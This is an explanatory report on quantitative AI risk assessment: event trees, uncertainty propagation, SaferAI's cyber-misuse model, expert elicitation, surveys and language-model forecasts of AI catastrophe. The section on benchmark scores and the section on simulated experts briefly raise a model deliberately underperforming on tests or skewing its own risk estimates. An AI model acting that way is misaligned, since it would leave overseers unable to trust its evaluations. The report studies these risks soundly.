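In the event tree, people act on 2 of the 20 dangerous answers a month without checking them. Of those 2, 1.6 lead to a wrong dose that does no damage, which leaves 0.4 injuries a month. For every injury there would be about 49 dangerous answers that hurt nobody, so after release the developer could expect to find many of these before the first injury.

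### Finding a number for each step

Where possible, assessors start from a base rate, how often an event has happened in comparable past cases. The designers might use data from an older chatbot to estimate the rate of dangerous answers, a survey about medicine leaflets to estimate the share of people who check, and a poison centre's records to estimate the chance of injury. None of these sources matches the new product exactly. For example, people mostly call a poison centre when something worries them, so its records would omit many harmless overdoses and the estimated chance of injury would be too high.

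Each probability must also apply to the cases that reach that step. Suppose the survey correctly found that people follow 1 in 10 of *all* dosing answers without checking. The rate for dangerous answers could still be different. If those answers tend to look odd, people might follow only 1 in 30 without checking, and the chain would give 0.13 injuries a month. If they sound unusually confident, people might follow 1 in 4, and the chain would give 1.0.

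### What happens to the uncertainty

Suppose the designers are 90% confident that each of the three probabilities lies within a factor of 3 of their best guess. Their 90% ranges are then 1 in 15,000 to 1 in 1,667 for the rate of dangerous answers, 1 in 30 to 3 in 10 for the share acted on unchecked, and 1 in 15 to 3 in 5 for the chance of injury. For simplicity, they treat the number of dosing conversations as known.

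Suppose also that each probability has a log-normal distribution, which means that its logarithm follows a bell curve. A guess is then as likely to be three times too high as three times too low. Multiplying probabilities adds their logarithms, and if the errors are independent, their spreads combine as the square root of the sum of the squares. The natural logarithm of 3 is about 1.10, so the combined spread is

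√(1.10² + 1.10² + 1.10²) ≈ 1.90, and e^1.90 ≈ 6.7.

The result is therefore uncertain by a factor of about 6.7 either way, from 0.06 to 2.7 injuries a month. The factor is less than 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 because independent errors partly cancel. The three guesses are unlikely to all be far too low.

The central value is still 0.4, but the mean is about 0.78 because the true number of injuries a month could be more than two above the central value but at most 0.4 below it. The expected number is 0.4 only if the assessor treats the three probabilities as known.

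The errors may not be independent. If the chatbot's users are older and sicker than the designers assumed, they may be less able to check a dose and more easily injured by it. An optimistic designer may also guess too low at every step. If the errors in all three probabilities are perfectly correlated, they don't cancel at all, and the factor is the full 27.

| | Steps independent | Steps move together |
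|---|---|---|
| 90% range, injuries a month | 0.06 to 2.7 | 0.015 to 11 |
| Median | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Mean | 0.78 | 3.0 |
| Chance that the rate is above 1 a month | 21% | 32% |
| Chance of at least one injury in a year | 91% | 82% |

Both columns use the same best guess for each step. Dependence nearly quadruples the mean but lowers the chance of any injury in a year, because it makes the chatbot more likely to be either very safe or very dangerous. An assessor who assumes independence without checking could therefore greatly understate the average harm while reporting the same central estimate.

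### Monte Carlo simulation

The log-normal chain can be solved exactly, but most chains can't, so analysts use Monte Carlo simulation for them. A computer picks a random value for each probability from its distribution, multiplies the values, records the result, and repeats this thousands of times. One draw might be 1 in 8,000, 1 in 6 and 1 in 4, which gives 0.52 injuries a month. The next might be 1 in 3,000, 1 in 20 and 1 in 8, which gives 0.21. After 10,000 draws, the analyst sorts the results, and the 500th and 9,500th mark the ends of the 90% range. To make the three probabilities rise and fall together, the computer picks one percentile for each draw, such as the 80th, and uses it for all three.

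Simulation also lets the analyst choose more suitable distributions. A log-normal distribution has no upper limit, so about 1 draw in 125 for the chatbot's last step would be a probability above 100%. The beta distribution avoids this because it stays between 0% and 100%. Ten million draws would give the range to more decimal places, but they wouldn't improve the three guesses it is based on.

### How finely to split the steps

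The designers could split "acts on it without checking" into smaller steps, such as whether the user reads the packet and whether a pharmacist notices. In their methodology paper, Murray and colleagues say smaller steps help because narrow questions are easier to answer, a detailed chain shows which step a safeguard should target, and a single test is more likely to match one small step.

Splitting steps also has drawbacks. An expert who judges a whole step can allow for routes that nobody has written down, but a detailed chain leaves them out. Two experts may also picture different mechanisms for neighbouring steps, so the combined figure may not describe anything that could happen. Murray and colleagues therefore stop splitting once an expert can estimate each part. They also leave a step whole if there are data on how often it succeeds but not on how it succeeds.

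As a rough rule, splitting a step makes an estimate more precise only if the parts are easier to estimate than the whole. In the previous example, if the designers split each of the chatbot's three steps in two and still knew each part only to within a factor of 3, the total would be uncertain by a factor of 14.7 instead of 6.7. To improve on 6.7, they would have to know each of the six parts to within a factor of about 2.2.

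More steps also create more ways for errors to be related. Jackson and colleagues point out that five parameters have 10 pairs that might be correlated, and ten parameters have 45. Most current models of AI risk assume the parameters are independent. Jackson and colleagues say this is rarely justified, since an AI system that is good at one stage of a task is often good at the others.

### SaferAI's method

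SaferAI, a non-profit organisation in Paris, has developed the most detailed published version of this approach for AI misuse. Murray and colleagues set out six steps:

1. Choose the scenarios to model.
2. Break each scenario into factors that people can estimate.
3. Estimate each factor for a world without AI.
4. Choose measurable indicators of what an AI model can do, such as benchmark scores.
5. Estimate how each factor changes as those scores rise.
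6. Combine the estimates by Monte Carlo simulation.

The main application is to cyber attacks. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) measures these attacks by the money they cost victims each year.

#### Choosing nine scenarios

The team combined types of attacker, target and attack into 560 possible scenarios, then cut these to nine with the help of four cybersecurity experts. The nine range from email fraud by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. Within each of two pairs, the scenarios differ mainly in the size of the target, to test whether AI lets the same attackers attack larger organisations.

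The team favoured attacks with a long record and kept only scenarios in which they expected AI to make a noticeable difference. Both choices are reasonable when time is limited, but the second means that the nine scenarios can't show how often AI increases the risk of cybercrime in general.

The first rule tends to exclude attacks that nobody has tried yet, such as an AI agent attacking a new kind of target on its own. Murray and colleagues argue that these attacks are probably a small part of the risk over the next 12 months. This argument gets weaker as the forecast gets longer. Participants in the 2026 workshop thought that many current methods effectively give a lower bound on risk because they cover only some scenarios. The estimates may not even be lower bounds, since an overestimate for one scenario could outweigh the missing scenarios. They can still help someone compare two safeguards,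 but they are poor evidence that a system is safe.

The diagram of a scenario can also omit ways an event could happen, so analysts can add a "leak" term, a small probability that the event happens in one of those ways. The leak term resembles the entry for unimagined scenarios that Kaplan and Garrick added to their list. SaferAI set the leak to zero for simplicity.

#### Four factors and a baseline

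Each scenario has four factors: the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes in a year, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a success. The first two multiply to give the total number of attempts, which corresponds to the number of dosing conversations in the chatbot's chain. As an invented example, 100 groups that each make 20 attempts a year, with a 5% chance of success and $200,000 of damage per success, would cause $20 million of damage a year. If AI raised every factor by 20%, the total would slightly more than double, because 1.2⁴ is 2.07, and small errors in the factors compound in the same way.

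The baseline is a world in which attackers have no AI, or get no real benefit from it. The team based it on reports from security companies, police and government agencies, mostly from the preceding two or three years. One expert reviewed each scenario. To test this kind of review, the team gave one expert 12 probabilities, three of which they had falsified along with the reasons for them. The expert objected to all three. This is encouraging, but the test covered only one person and three planted errors, and an error that comes from patchy data may be harder to spot than an invented one.

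The data are patchy. Attackers seldom report their failures, victims often keep quiet to protect their reputations, and different sources give widely different values for the same statistic. The baseline will also become harder to update. Jackson and colleagues expect that, as attackers adopt AI without saying so, researchers will no longer find reliable data on attacks made without it and may have to run experiments with volunteers instead.

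#### From benchmark scores to risk

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks for comparing AI models. The cyber study used two benchmarks with 40 tasks each. Cybench consists of puzzles from security competitions, and BountyBench uses real software flaws that companies had paid people to find. The team ranked the tasks by difficulty and measured each model's ability by the hardest task it could solve.

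The experts then estimated what each factor would be if attackers had full access to a model that could solve a given task and all the easier ones. These estimates map scores to risk, so an assessor can use a new model's score to look up its risk instead of asking the experts again.

The mapping depends on how much a benchmark reveals about real attacks. Participants in the 2026 workshop broadly agreed that benchmarks are better at showing that a capability exists than at showing how likely people are to use it or what would happen if they did. Benchmark puzzles don't change in response to an attack as real defenders do. Neither benchmark tests manipulating people, which is central to fraud, so the experts had to extrapolate from technical puzzles for those steps.

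The chatbot's designers would have the same trouble with an exam score. If an existing model got 98% on a pharmacy exam, its error rate would be 1 in 50, which is 100 times the 1 in 5,000 in the chain. But many wrong exam answers are harmless, and the public doesn't phrase questions the way an examiner does. Someone would have to judge how the two rates are related, and that judgement could easily affect the estimate more than the score does.

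A misleading score also affects many steps at once. If the testers fail to bring out a model's full ability, or the model deliberately underperforms, every factor that depends on the score will be too low. These errors move together and don't cancel, as in the chatbot's right-hand column. Murray and colleagues expect that uncertainty about the score would dominate all other uncertainties in a fuller risk model.

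### Nine experts and five simulated ones

Murray and colleagues asked human experts to estimate the effect of AI in one of the nine scenarios, ransomware attacks on small companies. Ransomware is malicious software that criminals use to extort money. The team approached 43 experts, and nine agreed to take part. Each had to give 50 estimates with ranges, one for each of ten factors at each of five levels of ability, and then do so again after a group discussion.

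Experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, than about probabilities. Their disagreement about quantities grew as the hypothetical AI became more capable. Part of the reason may be that a probability can't exceed 100%, while the number of attackers has no such limit. But the total is proportional to each quantity, so the disagreement matters whatever its cause.

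The experts also differed in how consistently they gave wider ranges when their estimates were further from the group's. Someone whose estimate is far from everyone else's has a reason to give a wide range. The correlation between distance and width averaged 0.38, but for individual experts it ranged from 0.08 (almost no relationship) to 0.8. A high correlation doesn't show that an expert is accurate, because the whole group could be wrong. One expert gave the same estimate for every level of AI ability, and in one case an expert's estimate with AI was a third of the baseline without it.

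Human estimates for all nine scenarios would have taken far more of the experts' time, so the team also used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. They described five different cybersecurity experts for it to play and asked for estimates from each. On the scenario that the human experts also assessed, the model's probabilities were within 6% of theirs on average and never more than 15% away, but its estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. These differences compounded, and the human experts' estimate of the increase in total risk was in places more than ten times the model's.

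The model's estimates also varied less than the human ones. This may reflect real agreement, or it may be because one model playing five roles does not provide five independent opinions. Sometimes the model predicted less risk from a more capable AI system, although it had been told that this system could do everything the weaker one could. Murray and colleagues suggest that the model's estimates of some tasks' difficulty may have been more accurate than their own ranking, or that it may have given too much weight to the details of a particular task.

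In separate checks, Murray and colleagues found that the simulated experts' answers differed by no more than 3.6 percentage points when the same AI model was described using one benchmark or the other. This consistency doesn't show that the estimates are well calibrated. The workshop paper also raises a concern about circularity because the tools that estimate the danger are built in the same way as the systems under assessment and could share their blind spots. A capable model might even recognise what its estimates are for and deliberately skew them. Human experts disagreed too much about quantities to provide a firm standard either.

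### Results of the cyber study

Murray and colleagues estimated that the best AI systems of October 2025 increased expected damage above the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios. The best scores then were 55% on Cybench and 12.5% on BountyBench. They estimated even more damage for a future system that could reliably do all the tasks. Amateur email fraud had the largest relative increase from the 2025 systems, which the simulated experts attributed to AI's ability to write personalised messages and gather information about targets.

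Simulated experts supplied the estimates behind these comparisons, and one human expert reviewed them for implausible values. The simulated experts gave lower quantities than people did on the one scenario where both took part, so the increases may be too small, though this difference may not hold for the other eight scenarios.

The two exceptions were ransomware attacks on large companies and espionage by states, where estimated risk fell. According to the simulated experts, the AI tools of the time could slow down or mislead a highly skilled attacker. Small reductions in several factors then produced a large reduction in the total. For example, if each of the four factors fell by 10%, the total would fall by 34%.

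The fall also has a statistical reason. The baseline ranges were often lopsided, with a long tail of very high values, whereas the simulated experts tended to give narrower and more symmetrical ranges. Losing that tail can lower the average even if the best guesses stay the same. In the chatbot example, the mean rate is 0.78 injuries a month with wide ranges, but 0.4 if the designers treat the same best guesses as certain. Part of the apparent benefit of AI in these two scenarios could therefore come from the simulated experts' overconfidence.

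No single factor explained the increases. In some scenarios AI mainly brought in more attackers, and in others it mainly raised the chance of success or the damage. The number of attempts per attacker was never the largest influence. The results did not show that AI consistently favoured either beginners or advanced groups. The study found no clear sign that AI would let ransomware attackers move on to larger targets, and its results for attacks on infrastructure were mixed.

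The spread of the estimates almost always grew with the AI's ability. In the human estimates for ransomware, the mean was higher than three-quarters of the distribution, which happens when a few very bad outcomes dominate the average. The chatbot's chain shows the same pattern when the values for its steps rise and fall together. Its mean rate is then 3.0, although three-quarters of the possible rates are below 1.5.

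In each run of the simulation, the team drew the values for all the factors from a single expert. This was a good choice because an expert who is pessimistic about one factor may be pessimistic about the rest, and mixing answers from different experts would have cancelled out some of that shared error. The method still leaves out other kinds of dependence. More criminals would presumably attempt an attack that had become more likely to succeed, but the method doesn't link those two factors. It also captures uncertainty about the average better than extreme events, so Murray and colleagues recommend modelling extreme events separately.

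The study advises against using its exact numbers for decisions and describes its results as illustrative. The advice is sound, particularly for the size of the increases, which depends most on the quantities experts disagreed about. The AI systems in the study are also more than a year old as of December 2026. The breakdown into factors is the part people can use now, because a critic who thinks the total is wrong can say which factor is wrong and by how much.

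### Estimating in orders of magnitude

Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, doubt that precise probabilities make sense for new and rare harms. They keep the structure of probabilistic risk assessment, the general name for the nuclear industry's approach, but ask assessors to place likelihood and severity in broad bands, each covering roughly a factor of 10.

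For likelihood they suggest a chain of only three factors, which Murray and colleagues quote:

P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(capability misused | exists) × P(harm occurs | misused)

The vertical bar means "given that". In an invented example, there is a 50% chance that a planned model will have a dangerous capability, a 1% chance that someone will then misuse it within a year, and a 10% chance that the misuse will cause harm. Multiplying these gives 0.0005, or 1 in 2,000, which an assessor would report as between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000. The formula suits deliberate misuse, but the chatbot's users don't misuse anything, so its designers would have to replace the middle factor with the chance that the fault appears and someone relies on it.

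A broad band is less falsely precise than "1 in 2,000", but it can still overstate what the assessor knows. The best estimate for the chatbot, 0.4 injuries a month, falls in the band from 0.1 to 1. Given the uncertainty in the chain, the true rate has a 67% chance of being in that band if the steps are independent and only a 43% chance if they move together. Bands can also separate similar rates and group very different ones, since 0.9 and 1.1 fall in different bands while 0.11 and 0.9 share one. An assessor can address both problems by reporting every band that the estimate's range covers.

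Wisakanto and colleagues put more effort than SaferAI into finding scenarios. In their method, assessors systematically examine a system's capabilities, its knowledge, what its surroundings allow it to do and the parts of society it could affect. They trace paths from the system to possible harms, and from harms back to the system. This should leave fewer gaps than starting from well-known attacks. But Murray and colleagues think it could produce an overwhelming number of scenarios, and nobody can study hundreds of them in the detail that SaferAI gave to nine.

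Wisakanto and colleagues also explain why engineering methods fit AI badly. An engineer can divide a power grid into generators, cables and switches, look up how often each fails and combine the rates. A neural network has no parts with known failure rates, and its behaviour may change with every update. The chatbot's chain doesn't need failure rates for parts of the model, because it treats the whole model as one step with a single rate of dangerous answers and divides only what happens around it. However, an update could still change that rate.

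### Networks instead of chains

A Bayesian network can show that one circumstance affects several steps, which is hard to show in a simple chain. The network is a diagram of variables joined by arrows, in which each variable has a table of its probabilities for every combination of values of the variables that point to it.

Suppose that 20% of the chatbot's dangerous answers come at night, when most pharmacies are closed. People act on 3 in 10 of the night-time answers without checking them, but on only 1 in 20 of the daytime ones. The average is still 1 in 10 and the total 0.4 injuries a month. But the network shows that 60% of the injuries follow night-time conversations, which gives the designers a reason to consider a telephone line staffed by pharmacists that the original chain did not. If the line reduced the share of night-time answers people act on without checking to 1 in 20, injuries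 would halve to 0.2 a month.

A network can also be used to reason backward from an outcome to the conditions that may have led to it. An investigator who learns that someone was injured would raise the probability that the conversation took place at night from 20% to 60%. Assessors can revise an estimate in the same way when they get a new test result or incident report.

Jackson and colleagues compare SaferAI's method with a proposal that uses Bayesian networks to judge whether AI-enabled cyber threats cross a threshold. The group includes people who worked on both methods, so the comparison isn't independent. SaferAI also models each scenario as a Bayesian network, but a sparse one in which each stage of an attack depends only on the previous stage and the benchmark score. The other proposal includes more of the surrounding system, such as the defenders' safeguards.

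A fuller network needs more probabilities. A yes-or-no variable that depends on ten others of the same kind needs 1,024 of them, one for each combination, and nobody has data for most of those. Standard networks also can't contain loops, so representing how attackers and defenders adapt to each other takes an extended model with still more unknowns. Workshop participants doubted that the extra detail was worthwhile with the data now available, because it could give a false impression of accuracy. For the chatbot, adding a variable for the time of day is useful, but adding twenty variables would mostly mean making up numbers.

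### Checking a chain before release

An insurer can compare a flood model with past floods, but nobody can do this for an AI catastrophe that has never happened, and waiting for one would defeat the purpose of the estimate. Jackson and colleagues suggest checking parts of a risk model instead. For example, researchers can set novices a task, give some of them access to an AI system and measure how much better that group does. The result can confirm or contradict one step in the chain of events that the risk model describes, although volunteers in a study have different motives from criminals.

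Several teams could also model the same risk in different ways. Workshop participants favoured this because climate scientists already do it. If two models give different estimates of the total risk but agree on which safeguard helps most, a decision-maker may still have the information they need. Agreement is weaker evidence when the models rely on the same data or experts, since any mistakes in these would affect both.

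A simpler precaution is to record the source of every number and what would make it out of date. The chatbot's designers might note that "1 in 10 act without checking" comes from a survey about leaflets and needs revising if people start to trust the chatbot more than a leaflet. Workshop participants generally preferred updating estimates after events like this, or after the release of a much more capable model, to updating them only on a fixed schedule.

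The designers can also work out in advance how much a new piece of evidence would help. Once they have a working model, they can test its answers about doses. Even if those tests gave the exact rate of dangerous answers, the uncertainty in the estimate of injuries would only fall from a factor of 6.7 to a factor of 4.7, because the other two steps depend on what people do with the answers and how their bodies react.

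## Asking experts, forecasters and language models for probabilities

Designers who have no data on what people do with a dangerous answer can ask people who have seen something similar, such as pharmacists, who know how customers use leaflets, or doctors at poison centres, who know what a double dose does. Expert elicitation is a structured procedure for getting probabilities from experts. Without the structure, experts tend to give ranges that are too narrow and to follow whoever in the group speaks first.

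### The IDEA protocol

Researchers have used the IDEA protocol ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate") in conservation, biosecurity and intelligence analysis. *A primer on expert elicitation with IDEA* (Jiang, Baribeau and colleagues, 2026) introduces it to people who run clinical trials for rare diseases.

A coordinator recruits a varied group of experts and sends them all the same question, such as "Of every 100 people who get a dangerous dose from the chatbot, how many will act on it without checking?" Each expert researches the question and answers alone. *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*, by Hemming, Burgman and colleagues, describes a four-step format for the answer. The expert gives the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best estimate, and then how confident they are, as a percentage, that the true value lies between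 the two limits. The limits come first so that experts consider how they could be wrong before they settle on a best estimate.

Suppose a pharmacist gives a lower limit of 4, an upper limit of 25 and a best estimate of 10, with 60% confidence in the range. Other experts will have chosen other levels of confidence, so the coordinator has to convert all the ranges to the same level before comparing them. The usual method scales the distance from the best estimate to each limit in proportion to the confidence level. Going from 60% to 90% multiplies each distance by 1.5, which moves the lower limit from 4 to 1 (10 − 1.5 × 6) and the upper limit from 25 to 32.5 (10 + 1.5 × 15). This is only a convention, and the pharmacist might have given different limits if asked for a 90% range directly.

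The group then sees everyone's answers without names and discusses them. They may find that one expert counted users who ring a pharmacist first as "acting on it" and another did not. After the discussion, each expert privately gives a second set of estimates, and the coordinator combines these without requiring the experts to agree. In *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020*, which used IDEA to rank emerging issues, the organisers kept scores anonymous in both rounds and did not seek consensus, to keep peer pressure out of the results.

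Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018), in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, tried the method on questions about natural resources. The pooled judgements were almost always better than those of individuals, and the discussion round cleared up ambiguous wording and improved the estimates further. Developers of the protocol also report, in *Reimagining peer review as an expert elicitation process*, that it has helped groups predict accurately which research findings would replicate. This is good evidence for using IDEA on questions about the chatbot's users, whose behaviour could later be observed, but weaker evidence for using it on events that have never happened.

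### Combining three estimates

A group of experts can talk until they agree on one probability, or a coordinator can combine their separate probabilities with a formula. *Mathematically aggregating experts' predictions of possible futures* calls the first approach behavioural and the second mathematical. The choice of formula can affect the combined probability more than the choice of experts does.

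Take the security gap that might let an intruder alter the chatbot's answers and injure 1,000 people. The maker asks three security experts how likely such an attack is within a year, and they say 0.1%, 1% and 10%. The arithmetic mean is

(0.1% + 1% + 10%) / 3 = 3.7%,

and the geometric mean, the cube root of the product, is

∛(0.001 × 0.01 × 0.1) = 0.01, or 1%.

The arithmetic mean assumes that one of the experts is right and that nobody knows which. If the true chance of an attack is equally likely to be 0.1%, 1% or 10%, the overall chance is their mean, 3.7%. The highest estimate accounts for most of this mean, which would still be 3.3% if the other two experts had said zero.

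Using the geometric mean assumes that all three experts are estimating the same true value and that each is as likely to be ten times too high as ten times too low, so that their errors cancel. A very low estimate can dominate the result. If the first expert had said 1 in a million, the geometric mean would have dropped to 0.1%, while the arithmetic mean would have stayed at about 3.7%. An estimate of zero would have made the geometric mean zero, whatever the others said. The same formula also puts the chance of no attack at 96.2%, so the chances of an attack and of no attack don't add up to 100%. Averaging the logarithms of the odds (the chance that an event happens divided by the chance that it doesn't) avoids this inconsistency and gives a 1.03% chance of an attack.

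Many surveys report the median, which is 1% here and doesn't depend on how far away the extremes are. The difference between the median and the mean is just as large in real surveys. When 1,321 AI researchers estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly permanent, their median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2% (Kauk, 2026, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*). Someone could quote either figure as the view of AI researchers.

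The choice of formula doesn't always affect the decision, however. The maker of the chatbot can first fix either the security gap or the dosing errors, which cause 4.8 expected injuries a year. An attack that would injure 1,000 people adds more expected injuries than that if its chance is above 0.48% a year. Both means are above 0.48%, so closing the gap should come first using either one. Only the most optimistic expert's estimate would have led the maker to fix the dosing errors first.

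### A Delphi study of 272 experts

IDEA is a variant of the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds and see the group's answers in between. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) used Delphi to compare 24 kinds of AI risk. They recruited 272 experts from 37 countries and ran three rounds between September and November 2025. After each round, the experts saw charts of the group's ratings, along with the reasons people had given.

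Experts rated each risk by dividing 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the five years to 2030. "Catastrophic" meant more than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial loss, or a comparable intangible harm such as a worldwide collapse of democracy. The experts gave ratings for two scenarios. In "business as usual", organisations and governments add no new safeguards specific to AI, and in "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

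| Risk | Chance of catastrophe by 2030, business as usual | With pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Centralisation of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |

Under business as usual, the average estimate was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. With mitigations, five stayed above 10% and all 24 stayed above 5%. Saeri and colleagues described the mitigations only briefly, so experts may have imagined quite different policies. The fall from 21.5% to 12% therefore doesn't measure the effect of any policy a government could adopt.

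The experts did not estimate the overall chance of a catastrophe, and combining the 18 figures into a total would be a mistake. Eighteen independent risks of 10% each would give an 85% chance of at least one catastrophe. But the categories overlap, since an AI system that helps someone build a bioweapon belongs under both "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons". If all the catastrophes tended to happen together, the total could be as low as 21.5%.

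Who took part probably affected the results. Of the 826 people whose invitations the team could track, 163 (20%) completed the survey. Other participants came through professional networks or volunteered through a public form. Of the 272 participants, 79% finished all three rounds. Each rated only the risks they knew about, so the number of raters per risk ranged from 34 to 163. Someone who has spent their career on bioweapons may know the most about them but also be unusually worried about them. The published 95% interval for dangerous capabilities, 16.9% to 26.4%, doesn't account for these selection effects. It describes how precisely the survey measured the panel's average, which could be wrong even if measured precisely.

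The threshold for a catastrophe is also lower than the word suggests. The team first set the financial limit at $10 billion, but raised it to $100 billion after a pilot because some of the risks already cause more than $10 billion of damage a year. Even with the higher limit, the scale treats a death as equivalent to $100,000 of damage, so experts who thought mainly about money could reach the "catastrophic" level quite easily.

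### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies how to predict rare and distant events, uses a much stricter definition. It regularly surveys AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting events such as elections and wars. For *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, it asked them in May and June 2026 how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity (now more than 800 million people) within five years.

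The median expert put the chance at 0.3% by 2030, 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100. The estimates depended heavily on how fast AI improves. The experts gave 1% by 2050 if AI in 2030 is still only a capable assistant, and 5% if it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

The institute also asked about a far smaller event, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage. The median expert gave this a 62% chance by 2050, the median superforecaster 70% and the median member of the public 35%. The same experts' median for the larger event by that year was 2%, and the two questions differed only in the size of the event.

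In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 study, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 specialists and 22 leading forecasters estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median specialist put it at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if language models could match a team of top virologists at solving laboratory problems. With safeguards on the models and checks on orders for synthetic DNA, the estimate fell to 0.4%. These estimates are for a single year. At 1.5% a year, the chance over ten years would be about 14%.

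### Forecasts by language models

A panel of experts is slow and expensive, and its members get tired. In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute launched the *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)*, a public dashboard of forecasts by language models. Each model searches the web, reads what it finds and submits probabilities with a short rationale. The forecasts are updated weekly.

The first ensemble in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) consisted of GPT-6 Astra, Fable 5.1, Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 Pro, and the dashboard shows the median of their four forecasts. The median probability of an AI-caused catastrophe that kills at least 10% of the world's population is 0.01% within 12 months, 0.47% by the end of 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100. For 2050, the four forecasts ranged from 1.5% (Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra). The ensemble's 6% is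 three times the human experts' 2%, but a different choice of models could have put it below the experts' figure.

Four models don't provide four independent expert opinions, because they learned from much of the same text and a model that searches the web can find the institute's own surveys. The simulated experts in SaferAI's cyber study also agreed with each other more than people did.

In November 2026, Kauk asked 241 language models from 33 developers for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment. Their median answer was 10%. The models' answers varied much less than those of the human researchers, who had answered the same question. The middle 90% of answers ran from 3.5% to 15.8% for the models and from 0% to 70% for the researchers. Letting the models reason for longer hardly changed their best estimates but raised the upper ends of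 their ranges. The models referred to surveys, experts or forecasters in 18% of their explanations.

Kauk concludes that the models' answers are probably not independent judgements and may suggest a consensus that doesn't exist among humans. The figures did rise with price, from about 7% for the cheapest models to about 13% for the most expensive. This could mean that more capable models estimate the danger better, but price is a rough measure of capability, and Kauk did not test whether the higher figures were more accurate. Unlike AIRO's models, Kauk's had no web access and answered a question with no deadline, so their 10% can't be compared directly with AIRO's figures.

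### What Amodei's 25% refers to

In announcing AIRO, the institute contrasted its experts' 0.3% and 2% with an estimate by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. It described his estimate as a 25% chance of human extinction within the next few decades. In the article it linked to, Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025), Amodei was responding to an interviewer who had asked for his "p(doom)", a slang term for the probability that AI destroys humanity or something comparable. He said that he hated the term, and gave a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly" and a 75% chance of them going "really, really well". He mentioned neither extinction nor a deadline. His two figures add up to 100%, which leaves no probability for a mixed outcome.

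Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, has put the chance of extinction at 10% to 20%. But the article also calls "doom" a catch-all for several paths to catastrophe, and people who compare such figures are often comparing estimates for different events.

| Who | Event | By when | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
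| Dario Amodei | Things go "really, really badly" | Not stated | 25% |
| Delphi experts, for dangerous capabilities | Over 1 million deaths, over $100 billion lost, or comparable harm | 2030 | 21.5% |
| 241 language models | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | Not stated | 10% |
| Institute's expert panel | At least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage | 2050 | 62% |
| Institute's expert panel | Over 10% of people die | 2030 | 0.3% |
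| Institute's expert panel | Over 10% of people die | 2050 | 2% |
| AIRO | At least 10% of people die | 2050 | 6% |

Amodei's figure of 25% is 83 times the expert panel's 0.3%. Much of that gap could come from the time period, since the panel's estimate rises to 5% when the deadline moves from 2030 to 2100. If AI also advances rapidly, the panel's estimate for 2100 is 10%, and Amodei's figure is only 2.5 times as high. The remaining gap could come from Amodei counting a broader range of outcomes. A permanent dictatorship that killed few people would presumably count as going "really, really badly" but not as a catastrophe in the survey. Amodei may also be more pessimistic than the panel, but nobody can tell which explanation is right because his figure doesn't refer to a defined event.

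Differences in definition don't explain every gap between the estimates. The expert panel gave the small event, which had a threshold of 50 deaths, at most a one-in-four chance by 2031. The Delphi experts gave almost as high a chance to a much larger harm from a single category of risk. They therefore seem to have been more worried, even though their scale also counted intangible harms.

In an earlier project, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI and asked them how likely AI was to cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. According to *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the concerned group, all specialists, put the probability at 20%, while the sceptical group, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. The first estimate is more than 160 times the second. Both groups were estimating the same event by the same date, so clarifying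 terms would not have closed the gap.

### How forecasts are scored

One way to choose between 20% and 0.12% would be to trust whoever has the better forecasting record, which is commonly measured with the Brier score. This is the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose a forecaster gives a 70% chance that the chatbot's maker will release a new version by June. If the maker does, the score is (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09. If not, it is 0.7² = 0.49. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% gets 0.25.

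The best language models now answer questions like this about as well as the best human forecasters. In July 2026, a model matched superforecasters on ForecastBench, the institute's test of forecasting ability. The institute cites this result as a reason to take AIRO seriously.

But a good average score is little evidence that a forecaster can estimate the chances of rare events. Suppose the true chance of some disaster is 1 in a million a year. One forecaster says exactly that and another says 1%, which is 10,000 times too high. If the year passes without a disaster, the second forecaster's score is only about 0.0001 worse than the first's. If the second forecaster had said 71% instead of 70% about the chatbot's new version, their score would have improved by 0.0059 when it came out, which is 59 times as much.

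Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, use a thought experiment to show how hard it is to detect a forecaster who overestimates small risks. One forecaster knows the true probability of every event. Another does too, but never gives a figure below 1%. The two answer separate sets of questions, whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0% and 100%. It would take on the order of a trillion questions to be 95% sure that the first forecaster would get the better Brier score. The second forecaster gives a wrong probability for only about 1 question in 100, and is off by less than one percentage point, so luck on the other 99 hides the difference.

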